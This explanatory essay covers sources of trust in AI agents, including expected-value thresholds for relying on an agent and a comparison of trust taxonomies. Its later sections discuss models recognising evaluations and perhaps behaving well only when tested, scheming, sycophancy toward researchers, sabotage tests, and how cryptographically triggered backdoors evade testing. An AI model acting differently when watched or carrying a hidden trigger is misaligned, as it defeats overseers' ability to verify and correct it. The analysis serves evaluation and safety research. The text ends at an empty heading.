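# Sources of trust in AI systems: behavioural, structural, reputational, cryptographic and social

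## What does it mean to trust an AI system?

Trust in an AI system is the willingness to depend on it for a task when it might fail and the failure would do harm. The subject once mostly concerned programs that gave advice, such as a credit score or a diagnosis. It now also covers AI agents, which are systems, usually built on large language models, that plan work, operate other software and delegate parts of the job to other agents. An agent may pay a supplier or change a company's code without anyone watching each step. Economists call whoever relies on an agent the *principal*. The principal can be a person, an organisation or another AI system, and always needs some reason to expect that the work will go well.

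Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, start from a common definition in sociology: A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts vulnerability to what B does. Belief alone is too little. Somebody who thinks highly of an agent but has never handed it anything merely has an opinion about it. And where nothing can go wrong there is nothing to trust, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* calls trust dangerous as well as important. Jacovi and colleagues draw an awkward consequence for research: a study that asks people whether they trust a model on some trivial task, where a wrong answer costs them nothing, measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. (Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine or only rely on one, but the arithmetic of the decision is the same either way.)

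### Trust to do what?

The statement "I trust this agent" is incomplete because it leaves out what the agent is trusted to do. Cook's *Trust in Society* (2001) sets out the political scientist Russell Hardin's view that trust is a relation with three parts: A trusts B to do X. For example, someone might trust a neighbour to look after the cat and the post but not trust him with the car.

Jacovi and colleagues use the word *contract* for any behaviour that a user trusts an AI system to keep to, whether or not there is a signed agreement. They insist that anyone who discusses trust in an AI system make the contract explicit. One of their examples is a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation of the model reveals that its errors fall mostly on certain kinds of case, a user can rely on it for the other kinds, even though its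 overall accuracy is unchanged. The model fails a contract to be correct in general but meets a narrower one to be correct on those other cases. The contract also includes the context of use, since a medical classifier can do well on samples that resemble its training data and badly on rare ones.

Suppose a local shop sells a certain laptop for 1,000 euros and a principal asks a shopping agent to find it for less online. That request bundles several contracts: compare prices correctly, buy this laptop and nothing else, and pay only a shop that exists. An agent can be excellent at comparing prices but poor at recognising fake shops. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) describes AI bots that accidentally steered shoppers to fake online shops that scammers had built with AI. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*,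 separates permission to spend from permission to judge, and a principal who grants the first often grants the second without noticing.

Nobody can check a contract afterwards if it was never written down. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol partly fills this gap by recording the information available to each participant in a purchase. These records help to reconstruct a disputed sale, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) warns that they do not help a shopper whose agent has bought something unapproved.

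### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the principal's attitude, while trustworthiness is the agent's actual disposition and ability to keep the contract. Because either can exist without the other, Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* if the agent's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the trustworthiness would change the trust.

Their example is a model with an attractive visual interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, because well-funded projects can afford both, but the interface doesn't improve the predictions. If the user trusts the model because of how it looks, that trust would remain even if someone ruined the model's accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues point to a medical case in which an interface could make doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate. The literature calls this kind of over-reliance misuse.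 The opposite error is disuse, as when a shopper reads that one company's agent paid a fake shop and stops using a different company's agent that reliably avoids fake shops.

Trust can turn out well without being warranted. If a user trusts a model because of its interface, that trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent. Jacovi and colleagues describe an experiment to test for warranted trust, in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, secretly make it worse or better, and then measure their trust again. The size of the shift shows how much of the trust was warranted.

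Developers retrain AI systems regularly, so the principal's evidence is always about an earlier version. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) proposes that a retrained system is still the same system when it performs the same function, is judged by the same criteria of trustworthiness, and keeps a compatible level of trustworthiness. But to use this rule to carry old evidence over to the new version, a principal must already know that the new version is about as trustworthy as the old one, which is what the evidence was supposed to establish.

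### When relying on an agent pays

The sociologist James Coleman treated the decision to trust as a bet. His *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1981/82) retells the story of a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros one Friday afternoon because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. The bank's Norwegian manager arranged the payment within minutes, and nobody signed anything. The manager knew exactly what the bank could lose and roughly how much future business it could gain from the shipowner, but he had to estimate the chance of repayment.

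Write p for the chance that the agent performs, G for the principal's gain if it does, and L for the loss if it does not. A principal with no particular taste or distaste for risk should rely on the agent when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

Coleman writes this as p/(1 − p) > L/G. Solving for p gives p > L/(L + G), where L/(L + G) is the threshold the agent has to exceed.

In the laptop example, the principal saves 20 euros if the agent finds the laptop online for 980 euros, and loses 980 euros if the agent pays a fake shop. The threshold is 980/1,000, so p must exceed 0.98. An agent that gets it right 95 times in 100 would lose its principal an average of 30 euros per purchase (0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 980). Both mismatches between trust and trustworthiness therefore cost the shopper money. A shopper who gives up an agent with a p of 0.99 because of a stranger's mishap forgoes an average gain of 10 euros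 per purchase. A shopper persuaded by an attractive interface that a 0.95 agent is a 0.99 agent expects to gain 10 euros per purchase but loses 30 on average.

If the principal forbids the agent to pay more than 80 euros before the laptop arrives, L drops to 80 and the threshold drops to 80/100, or 0.8. The same 0.95 agent then earns its principal an average of 15 euros a purchase, although the agent itself has not improved. This works only if the cap doesn't reduce the gain. If the cheapest shops refuse such terms and the saving shrinks to 10 euros, the threshold rises again to 80/90, about 0.89.

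*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses "trust" for this kind of threshold, which each principal sets privately for each task, and "reputation" for an agent's public record. An agent with a good record can therefore fall below the threshold for a particular high-stakes task. The paper also proposes giving agents more or less authority depending on the trust they have earned, with caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight for those that have earned little.

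Bigger tasks do not in themselves require a higher p, because the threshold stays at 0.98 if G and L are both multiplied by a hundred. But the principal can afford more checking when more money is at stake. A check that costs 50 euros is not worth buying for a saving of 20 euros, but it is for a saving of 2,000. This is a good reason to make checks grow with the value at risk, as they do in ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for dealings between agents that do not know each other. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes this design, which uses ratings from past clients for small jobs and staked money or cryptographic validation for large ones.

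James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that Coleman's condition takes p as given, without explaining how the principal estimates it, and assumes that a principal who declines to trust walks away. Real principals can monitor, insure or sue. If the laptop buyer can vet each shop for 5 euros' worth of time and never misses a fake, the 0.95 agent becomes worth 14 euros a purchase (0.95 × 20 − 5) with no cap. The condition also leaves out risk. A student with 1,000 euros in the bank would sensibly want a p above 0.98.

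Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, go further and argue that a single number leaves out the structure of beliefs and goals that makes up trust, including a theory of the other party's mind. They have a point. Suppose one agent fails one time in 20 because it misreads web pages, and another fails equally often because somebody pays it to. The two agents have the same p, but a principal should treat them very differently because the second will choose when to fail. That seems a reason to estimate p for the purchase at hand instead of the average purchase, but not a reason to drop the formula.

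### Five sources of trust

A principal who falls short of the threshold can look for better information about p. According to Coleman, the purpose of information is to move the estimate away from the point of indifference, in either direction, so bad news about an agent is as useful as good news. A principal can also reduce L, as the cap does. The sociologist Carol Heimer, as summarised by Cook, makes nearly the same distinction between reducing uncertainty and reducing vulnerability. She thinks that modern societies, full of strangers, tend to favour reducing vulnerability, through contracts and insurance.

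Another option is to change what the agent or its maker stands to gain. Suppose the law required the maker to refund the 980 euros whenever they were lost. An agent with p = 0.95 would cost its maker an average of 49 euros a purchase in refunds, so the maker would profit from raising p to 0.99 if this cost less than 39 euros a purchase. The principal would lose only the trouble of claiming the refund.

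Scholars have classified the reasons for relying on an agent in many ways, and for AI agents it is useful to distinguish five sources of trust. *Behavioural* trust comes from what the principal has observed the agent do, in tests or in use. *Structural* trust comes from limits on what the agent can do, whatever it intends. *Reputational* trust comes from what others report about the agent, including professional auditors, users and other agents. *Cryptographic* trust comes from mathematical evidence, including formal proof, that the principal can check without having to believe the agent. *Social* trust comes from relationships, norms, law, liability, money at risk and anything else that gives someone a reason to make the agent behave well.

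Behaviour and reputation mostly provide evidence about p, structural limits mostly reduce L, and social arrangements mostly change incentives. These matches are loose, since a list of approved shops is a structural limit but raises p. Cryptographic evidence usually informs one narrow part of p, such as whether a payment record is genuine, and doesn't show whether the purchase was sensible. Recommendations and guarantees can look alike from outside, but Coleman notes that an adviser who turns out to be wrong loses only credibility, while a guarantor loses money. Hambros was a guarantor, so it would still have owed Amsterdam the £200,000 if the shipowner had defaulted.

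### The cost of faking a sign

Nobody observes p directly, so the principal infers it from a test score, a rating, a certificate or a promise. In a chapter that Cook also summarises, Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta call "Can I trust this person to do X?" the primary problem of trust. The secondary problem is whether to trust the signs that the person is trustworthy. Hambros faced this problem too, because a voice on a telephone is easy to imitate, however good the shipowner's credit.

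One way to test a reason for trusting an agent is to ask how hard it would be for an untrustworthy agent to show the same sign. A language model can write that it checks every shop as easily when that is false as when it is true. But a dealer who knows that a used car is bad cannot afford to give it a three-year guarantee. *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2013) gives this example and states the condition formally. A sign separates trustworthy from untrustworthy parties if it costs more than a cheat would gain by being trusted, but less than an honest party expects to gain from the whole series of future dealings.

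Suppose a dishonest maker's shopping agent sends the 980 euros to an accomplice, while an honest maker expects to earn 1,500 euros in fees from the same customer over the years. A sign that costs 1,200 euros separates the two, because only the honest maker can earn that money back. A 200-euro sign doesn't, because the dishonest maker would still profit after buying it. But if the 80-euro cap limits the theft to 80 euros, the 200-euro sign is enough, so a structural limit can make other evidence more believable. This assumes that the maker pays for the sign again with each customer. If a dishonest maker can pay once and show the same certificate to a thousand people, the certificate has to cost far more to deter them.

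A sign can be useful even if it can be faked, and how much faking a principal can tolerate depends on the threshold. Suppose that nine in ten agents in a marketplace always perform, the tenth never does, and every good agent displays a badge. If half the bad agents display it too, an agent with a badge is good with probability 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. The uncapped laptop purchase requires 0.98, which badged agents would meet only if fewer than about 18 per cent of the bad agents managed to get a badge. The capped purchase requires only 0.8, so the badge is unnecessary there, because an agent picked at random is good with probability 0.9.

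Przepiorka and Diekmann found something similar in laboratory experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland. They let people spend money to signal that they were trustworthy, and expected this to raise trust where it had been low. Trust did not rise overall, and under some conditions it fell. They attribute this to the many participants who behaved decently despite having a selfish reason to cheat, which meant the costly signal did little to distinguish trustworthy people from the rest.

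## How have the sources of trust been classified?

Sociologists, management scholars, engineers and computer scientists have all listed reasons for trusting someone or something. Their lists overlap but mostly don't compete, because the authors were answering different questions. Some asked what qualities a trustworthy party has, and others asked how anyone can tell whether a party has them. A few asked what makes people or machines behave well regardless of those qualities.

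### What the agent is like

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, wanted to explain why somebody at work trusts one colleague more than another. Earlier writers had named anything from a single characteristic to ten, and Mayer and colleagues reduced these to three. *Ability* is the set of skills that lets a person get results in a particular field. *Benevolence* is the wish to do good to the one who trusts, apart from any profit in it. *Integrity* means keeping to principles that the one who trusts finds acceptable, so a colleague who always looks after himself is consistent but lacks integrity. (They point out that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has a similar trio for public speakers: intelligence, character and goodwill.)

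Their example is an employee looking for a mentor. An honest mentor who doesn't know the company is little help. A mentor who is able and honest but has no attachment to the employee might hear about a mistake and use the information for the company's benefit. A kind mentor who doesn't know what to share with whom could damage the employee's career.

These traits distinguish kinds of failure that the single number p combines. Of the two agents that each fail one time in 20, the one that misreads web pages lacks ability, and better software might fix it. The bribed agent reads web pages well but lacks integrity, so better software would only make it better at cheating. The traits don't provide a way to tell which of the two agents one has. On that question, Mayer and colleagues say only that people can learn about someone's integrity early, from third parties and by watching, while evidence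 of benevolence builds up over the course of a relationship.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines to explain why people rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept relying on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See sorted the information that people need into *performance* (what the automation does), *process* (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and *purpose* (why its designers built it). They matched performance to ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence.

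Matching purpose to benevolence shifts the question from the motives of the trusted party, such as a mentor, to those of the designer who gave the machine its purpose. A principal who wants to know whether a shopping agent is meant to find the cheapest laptop or to steer buyers towards shops that pay a commission would learn more from how its maker earns money than from a few sample purchases.

Lee and See add that people infer one kind of information from another. People take good performance as a sign of a sound process, and a sound process as a sign of a good purpose. Lee and See also report that trust based on several kinds of information is steadier than trust based on one. But steadier trust isn't necessarily better justified. The bribed agent performs well 19 times in 20, but a principal who infers a good purpose from that record will be wrong.

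These classifications are partly psychological, so they include things that make people trust an AI system without giving them good reason to. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) divides the influences on trust in an AI agent into its name, exterior, behaviour and interior. It lists an easily pronounced name and a polite smile alongside accuracy and privacy protection. That may help someone who designs agents, but a principal shouldn't rely on the smile, or on the attractive interface, because both would remain if someone ruined the agent's accuracy.

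### How the principal knows

*Production of Trust* (1986), a historical chapter by the sociologist Lynne Zucker, examines where trust in an economy came from between 1840 and 1920 and distinguishes three forms. *Process-based* trust grows out of past dealings. *Characteristics-based* trust depends on who somebody is, such as their family or background. *Institution-based* trust depends on formal structures such as professional licences. Lee and See illustrate this third form with engineers, whom people trust without having met them because of the education and regulation behind the job.

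Institutions matter most where other forms of trust are unavailable. According to Organization Studies' *Call for Submissions* (2022), trust is most relevant when uncertainty is high, which is also when it is hardest to produce, and institutions produce it largely by reducing that uncertainty. *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, 2017), which Zucker co-wrote, proposes that different degrees of uncertainty require different forms of trust. A shopper trying a newly released AI agent has no past dealings with it and knows nothing of its background except its maker's name. If Zucker's scheme carries over to AI, such a shopper has to rely heavily on institutions.

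Computer scientists met the same problem when they began to build systems in which programs deal with other programs. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, consider systems that agents can join and leave at any time. The agents have different owners, may lie, and answer to no central authority. Each agent therefore has to estimate for itself how well a possible partner will perform. Huynh and colleagues' model, FIRE (from *fides*, Latin for trust, and *reputation*), draws on four kinds of information:

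- *interaction trust*, from the agent's own past dealings with the partner;
- *role-based trust*, from a relationship between the two, such as having the same owner;
- *witness reputation*, from the reports of others who have dealt with the partner;
- *certified reputation*, from references that the partner itself presents.

FIRE uses four sources of trust because any of them can be missing. An agent that has just joined has no past dealings, may have no relationship with anyone, and may not find a witness in time. It can still ask a possible partner for references, as an employer asks a job applicant. Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated marketplace where consumer agents chose among providers of varying quality. Consumers that combined the sources did better than those that used only one or two, and certified references made the model considerably more robust. References can mislead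 because the partner chooses which ones to show. A provider with 40 satisfied clients and 10 cheated ones will present the satisfied ones.

Huynh and colleagues also explain why a certificate of identity isn't enough for a principal choosing an agent. Access-control systems protect a resource from its users, with rules such as letting a registered user with a valid credit card book flights. The principal, however, is the user and needs protection from the provider. A certificate can establish who the provider is, but a correctly identified provider can still do bad work.

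Jacovi and colleagues, who want trust to be warranted, divide its causes into two kinds. *Extrinsic* trust comes from a model's outward behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be a test set, data from actual use, or the opinion of an expert who has examined the model. In each case the user is trusting the evaluation, so a high score on a test set that doesn't resemble what the user will ask of the model justifies little trust.

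*Intrinsic* trust comes from the way a model reaches its decisions, as when the doctor supports a diagnosis by citing respected studies. The user must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match the user's idea of good reasoning for the task. For example, someone who considers the number of commas in a text irrelevant can gain some trust by learning that a model ignores commas. A user who has no idea what to look for can't gain any intrinsic trust, even in a very simple model. With language models, the true reasoning is hard to know. When a shopping agent explains why it chose a shop, the explanation is also model output, so the user still needs a reason to think that it describes what happened.

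### What keeps an agent in line

The security writer Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, starts from society as a whole, and asks what induces people to behave well enough for strangers to deal with each other. He names four systems: morals, concern for reputation, law, and security technologies that constrain behaviour. Morals and reputation work from person to person and support what he calls interpersonal trust. Law and technology support what he calls social trust, which scales better. One can ask a friend to take a parcel across town, but a worldwide delivery service needs laws and technology. (Schneier's "social trust" therefore includes technical limits, which among the five sources count as structural.)

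His own example doesn't quite fit the division. He thinks Uber made taxi driving safer because its rules and technology let a driver and passenger who have never met be confident that neither will cheat or attack the other. But he adds that both are competing for star rankings. Reputation therefore also operates between strangers, on a very large scale.

"Reputation" also means something different for Schneier than it does in FIRE. In FIRE, it is information from witnesses about what an agent has done, which the principal uses to adjust its estimate of p. For Schneier, it is a motive, because the driver behaves well to keep a good rating. The motive can be absent even when the information is favourable, as when an agent with an excellent record is on its last job before its owner retires it.

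In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) identify six models of trust in the protocols that AI agents use to find, instruct and pay each other. A *claim* is an agent's description of itself. A *brief* is a signed credential, usually from a third party. A *proof* is cryptographic evidence, such as a tamper-evident log or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A *stake* is collateral that the agent loses if it misbehaves. *Reputation* pools the ratings of others, and *constraint* limits what the agent can do.

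Hu and Rong then show how existing protocols mix these models. In Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), each agent publishes a card that lists its skills, so the protocol depends mainly on claims and on the access controls that companies put around their agents. The Agent Payments Protocol relies more on briefs, proofs and constraints. ERC-8004 combines claims, briefs, reputation, proofs and stakes. They conclude that no single model is enough, and they sort tasks into four tiers of risk, with higher tiers requiring more of the models.

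### The classifications side by side

The table puts each category under the source of trust closest to it. The traits that Mayer and colleagues list aren't sources, so they appear under the source most likely to reveal them.

| | Behavioural | Structural | Reputational | Cryptographic | Social | No clear place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zucker | process | – | institutions (certification) | – | institutions (law, professions) | characteristics |
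| Mayer and colleagues | ability, benevolence | – | integrity | – | – | – |
| Lee and See | performance | – | – | – | purpose | process |
| Huynh and colleagues | interaction trust | – | witness reputation, certified reputation | – | role-based trust | – |
| Schneier | – | security technology | – | – | law, concern for reputation | morals |
| Jacovi and colleagues | extrinsic (tests, use) | – | extrinsic (expert opinion) | – | – | intrinsic |
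| Hu and Rong | – | constraint | reputation, brief | proof, brief | stake | claim |

The structural and cryptographic columns are nearly empty, probably because much of this literature began with trust between people. An employer can't test an employee in a sealed environment or demand a mathematical proof of what he will do. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor or control the other party, which excludes such checks.

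None of Hu and Rong's six models is based on the principal's own experience of the agent. That omission makes sense for agents that meet only once, but a company that has used the same agent for a year has its own record, which it has less reason to doubt than strangers' ratings.

The last column shows that some categories are hard to place among the five sources. Lee and See's process and Jacovi and colleagues' intrinsic trust both involve examining how a system works inside, which goes beyond observing its behaviour. A formal proof captures this only where somebody can state the desired property mathematically. Morals are hard to place for another reason. If an agent had morals, they would be part of its trustworthiness, and the principal would still need evidence of them.

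### Claims, credentials and stakes

An agent's description of itself is very weak evidence. In the marketplace where nine in ten agents perform, both good and bad agents can write that they check every shop, so a principal who reads this still has a 0.9 chance of picking a good one. A false claim need not be a lie, because a language model can hallucinate a skill that it lacks. Hu and Rong keep claims on their list because agents need them to find each other, and because no outside authority can continuously certify details such as an agent's current availability. A claim can be informative when it goes against the agent's interest. For example, an agent that turns down work by admitting that it can't recognise fake shops is more believable than one that claims it can.

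A signed credential relies on both cryptographic and reputational trust. Suppose an auditor signs a statement that a shopping agent reliably avoids fake shops. Anyone can use the signature to check that the statement came from the holder of the auditor's key and hasn't been altered since, but they must rely on the auditor's reputation to judge whether the agent was tested properly. Either source of trust can fail on its own, because a thief may steal the auditor's key or the auditor may sign a careless report. The statement may also become false after it is signed, which is why Hu and Rong want credentials to expire quickly and issuers to be able to revoke them.

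Stake is an incentive and doesn't record the agent's past behaviour. For example, the maker of a shopping agent might deposit 1,200 euros and forfeit it if the agent is caught sending the buyer's 980 euros to an accomplice. If the buyer catches three thefts in four, a dishonest maker expects to lose 900 euros of the deposit per theft and keeps 980, so stealing still pays. The deposit deters theft only if the chance of detection exceeds 980/1,200, or about 82 per cent. Hu and Rong argue more generally that stakes depend on reliable detection and on an agent that cares about losing the money. A large enough deposit can still serve as a sign of honesty, like the guarantee on a used car, and if the forfeited money goes to the buyer, the stake also reduces L.

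### Is constraint a source of trust?

Hu and Rong describe constraint as a substitute for trust, not a measure of it. Limiting what an agent can do reduces the principal's need to predict what it will do, but doesn't show whether the agent is competent or honest. Mayer and colleagues reason similarly about people. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. This cooperation isn't trust, because the employee risks almost nothing.

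The argument may rule out transparency and proof, as well as constraint, as sources of trust. *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, 2025) holds that trust requires some uncertainty, so full transparency would remove the need for trust and leave only a calculation of risk. On this view, a perfect proof of everything an agent would do would not be a source of trust either.

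The objection is correct about evidence. The 80-euro cap made the 0.95 agent worth using but did not change p. A long record under the cap also shows little about what the agent would do without it, particularly if the agent is dishonest but 80 euros isn't worth stealing.

But the principal still has to decide whether to rely on the agent. With the cap, the threshold is 0.8, so an agent that performs only seven times in ten would lose the principal an average of 10 euros per purchase (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 80). The principal could ignore p only if the limit removed the loss entirely, and few limits do, because an agent can still cause harm in ways the limit permits. A cap is therefore a reason to rely on an agent, but it is not evidence of the agent's character. Hu and Rong say that constraint shifts trust from the agent to the framework around it. In the laptop case, the principal must also trust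 the payment system to block spending above 80 euros.

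## How much can observed behaviour establish?

A shopper who has watched an agent make 50 good purchases has evidence about p without taking anyone's word for it. But 50 purchases is a small sample, and the agent may have behaved well because it noticed someone watching.

### Counting clean trials

Take first an agent that does not react to being tested. Suppose that it fails with the same probability q on every task, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it gets through n tasks without failing is then (1 − q)^n. For an agent that fails once in 100 tasks, the chance of 300 clean tasks in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, and a worse agent would manage it less often. After 300 clean trials, statisticians therefore put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For any large n, solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives

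q ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

The uncapped laptop purchase requires p to exceed 0.98, so a cautious shopper would want to see about 150 clean purchases. With the 80-euro cap, the threshold is 0.8 and 14 are enough. (The shortcut gives 15 because it is slightly too strict when n is small.) The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that judges a partner by its record, whether or not the agent draws the right conclusion.

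Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. An agent might earn its principal 20 euros per task but could lose 2 million euros by wiping a database. The principal should accept a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 100,000, and establishing that bound takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. At one euro per run, the tests would cost as much as the agent earns in 15,000 tasks. A single failure would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 470,000 runs.

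Some bad agents will also pass by luck. If a developer tries 20 versions that each fail on average once in 100 tasks, the chance that at least one completes 300 trials without failing is about 63 per cent. The developer can release that version and truthfully report its 300 clean trials, and a principal who doesn't know about the other 19 versions will overestimate its reliability.

### Do the trials resemble the job?

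The 3/n rule holds only if the trials come from the same mix of situations as the agent's real work. If one real purchase in 20 leads the agent to a fake shop, and it pays half of the fake shops it meets, it fails in 2.5 per cent of purchases, which is too often for the uncapped laptop. A tester who uses only genuine shops could run 3,000 trials without seeing a failure. Buying the same laptop from the same shop 300 times is hardly better, since that is close to repeating one trial. Scammers also look for whatever fools the agent, so the real work can become harder after the tests have ended.

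Results for a model may also not carry over to a product built on it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the software around it, such as prompts, memory and tools, and C is the context of use. They describe two medical assistants that no test of the model alone can distinguish, because both are built on the same model. When asked about a drug interaction, one answers directly, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medicines and allergies.

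A principal also cannot assume that a good wrapper works on every model. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three leading models the same instructions for helping users check their answers. One model rose to the top score and another did not improve. A shopper therefore learns most by testing the complete agent with the tools and payment limits it will have in use.

### An agent that recognises the test

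Now suppose that the agent can tell a test from a real purchase. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an agent is good after a clean set of trials:

P(good | clean) = P(clean | good) × P(good) / [P(clean | good) × P(good) + P(clean | bad) × P(bad)]

Suppose nine in ten agents in a marketplace are good, so an agent picked at random has a 0.9 probability of being good. Good agents pass every test, and bad ones steal in one purchase in 20, whether or not they are being tested. A bad agent gets through 100 test purchases without stealing with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.006, so a clean record raises the probability that the agent is good to more than 0.999. But if bad agents recognise every test and behave well in it, their records are always clean too, and the probability stays at 0.9 however many tests are run.

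Whether tests catch a thief that recognises them imperfectly depends on how cautious it is. A thief that steals whenever it fails to spot a test, and misses one test in 20, again has a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving 100 trials. A more cautious thief, which steals only when it is nearly certain that a purchase is real, gives up some opportunities but passes the tests. Its caution also benefits the principal, because an agent that suspects tests everywhere will behave well in much of its real work.

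However, a model that knows it is being tested may not behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, from *evaluation invariance*, behaving the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If an agent is invariant, clean trials are as informative as the 3/n rule implies, even if it recognises every one as a test. But invariance is much harder to measure than awareness.

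### How often do models notice?

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, says his team first saw spontaneous evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025. He estimates in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that it appeared in perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of runs. Later figures are far higher, but they measure several different things.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published one of the more careful designs in April 2026. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 would sabotage safety research when working as a research assistant inside an AI company. Another model played the human users and simulated the output of the software tools. An automatic grader flagged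 a few runs as sabotage, but the researchers read a sample of these and found only false alarms.

They then measured awareness in two ways. One was to count how often a model raised the possibility of a test unprompted. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 36.3 per cent with it. For the pre-release Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 per cent. GPT-5 never raised the possibility, but this means little because the researchers could not see its reasoning. Models that did raise it often went on to treat the situation as real.

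The other way was to ask the models outright. The researchers took tasks from their own institute's everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and ran the same tasks in their simulation. When they showed a model a real record and a simulated one and asked which was the test, most models did worse than chance. The best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. But the models could recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, and they often pointed to the unusually high stakes. Souly and colleagues conclude that better simulation removes most of the clues in the environment, such as implausible tool output, but not the clues in the task. This is a problem because a principal most needs to know how a model will behave when the stakes are high.

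The figures have risen since then. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, AISI found in December 2026 that in 96 per cent of runs in one test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model behaved well whenever it considered this, then at that rate only about 12 of 300 clean runs would be evidence of how it behaves when it does not. Those 12 runs would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 22 per cent. This is a worst case, because a model may consider the question without concluding that it is being evaluated, or without acting on its conclusion.

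Anthropic has tried to get closer to measuring whether models act on their awareness of being tested. According to cheema, the company's investigators used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, on records of its automated tests. A second model then scored how strongly awareness of a test was connected to something the tested model chose to do. The connection was clear in 43 per cent of records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't report in which direction the choices changed, or by how much. The measure would count both a model that double-checks its work because it expects a grade and a model that hides a theft.

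Researchers also disagree about why a model might behave differently when tested. Many interpret the difference as scheming, meaning that the model hides its real goals. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may instead be giving AI researchers the interesting results they seem to want. Models that were told they were serving real users still classified 15 to 55 per cent of conversations as tests. Prompts in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. If Baek and colleagues are right, some tests make models look worse than they are. That would reassure principals, but it would not make tests that find no misbehaviour more informative, because a model that adapts to its audience can also behave well when the audience seems to want that.

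### Backdoors that no test can find

An agent may also pass every test without recognising that it is being tested. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who pays an outside company to train a classifier, such as a program that approves or refuses loans. A dishonest company can plant a *backdoor*, a secret way to change the classifier's answer by altering an input slightly.

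Their first theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe. For any training method, the company can then produce a backdoored classifier that nobody can efficiently tell from an honest one by trying inputs. "Efficiently" means in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the secret key. The backdoored classifier checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves like the honest classifier. Anyone with the key can sign any loan application by changing it slightly. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see anything wrong, so running a billion test applications instead of a thousand would not help.

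Someone who could read the program might notice the signature check. The second theorem covers this case, but only for certain simple models. One uses random Fourier features, a method that transforms the data with random numbers and then fits a simple classifier to the result. A dishonest trainer can choose numbers that look random but contain a backdoor. If a problem related to lattice cryptography is as hard as cryptographers think, even a client with all the model's weights and its training data cannot efficiently detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a small neural network under a different assumption.

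Neither theorem shows that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a shopping agent or that one could arise by accident, and the second doesn't cover large language models. The first rules out a general method of certifying a model by questioning it when its trainer may be dishonest. The client can still train the model, or remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe averaging a classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input, which blocks backdoors that depend on small changes to the input.

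### What tests do reveal

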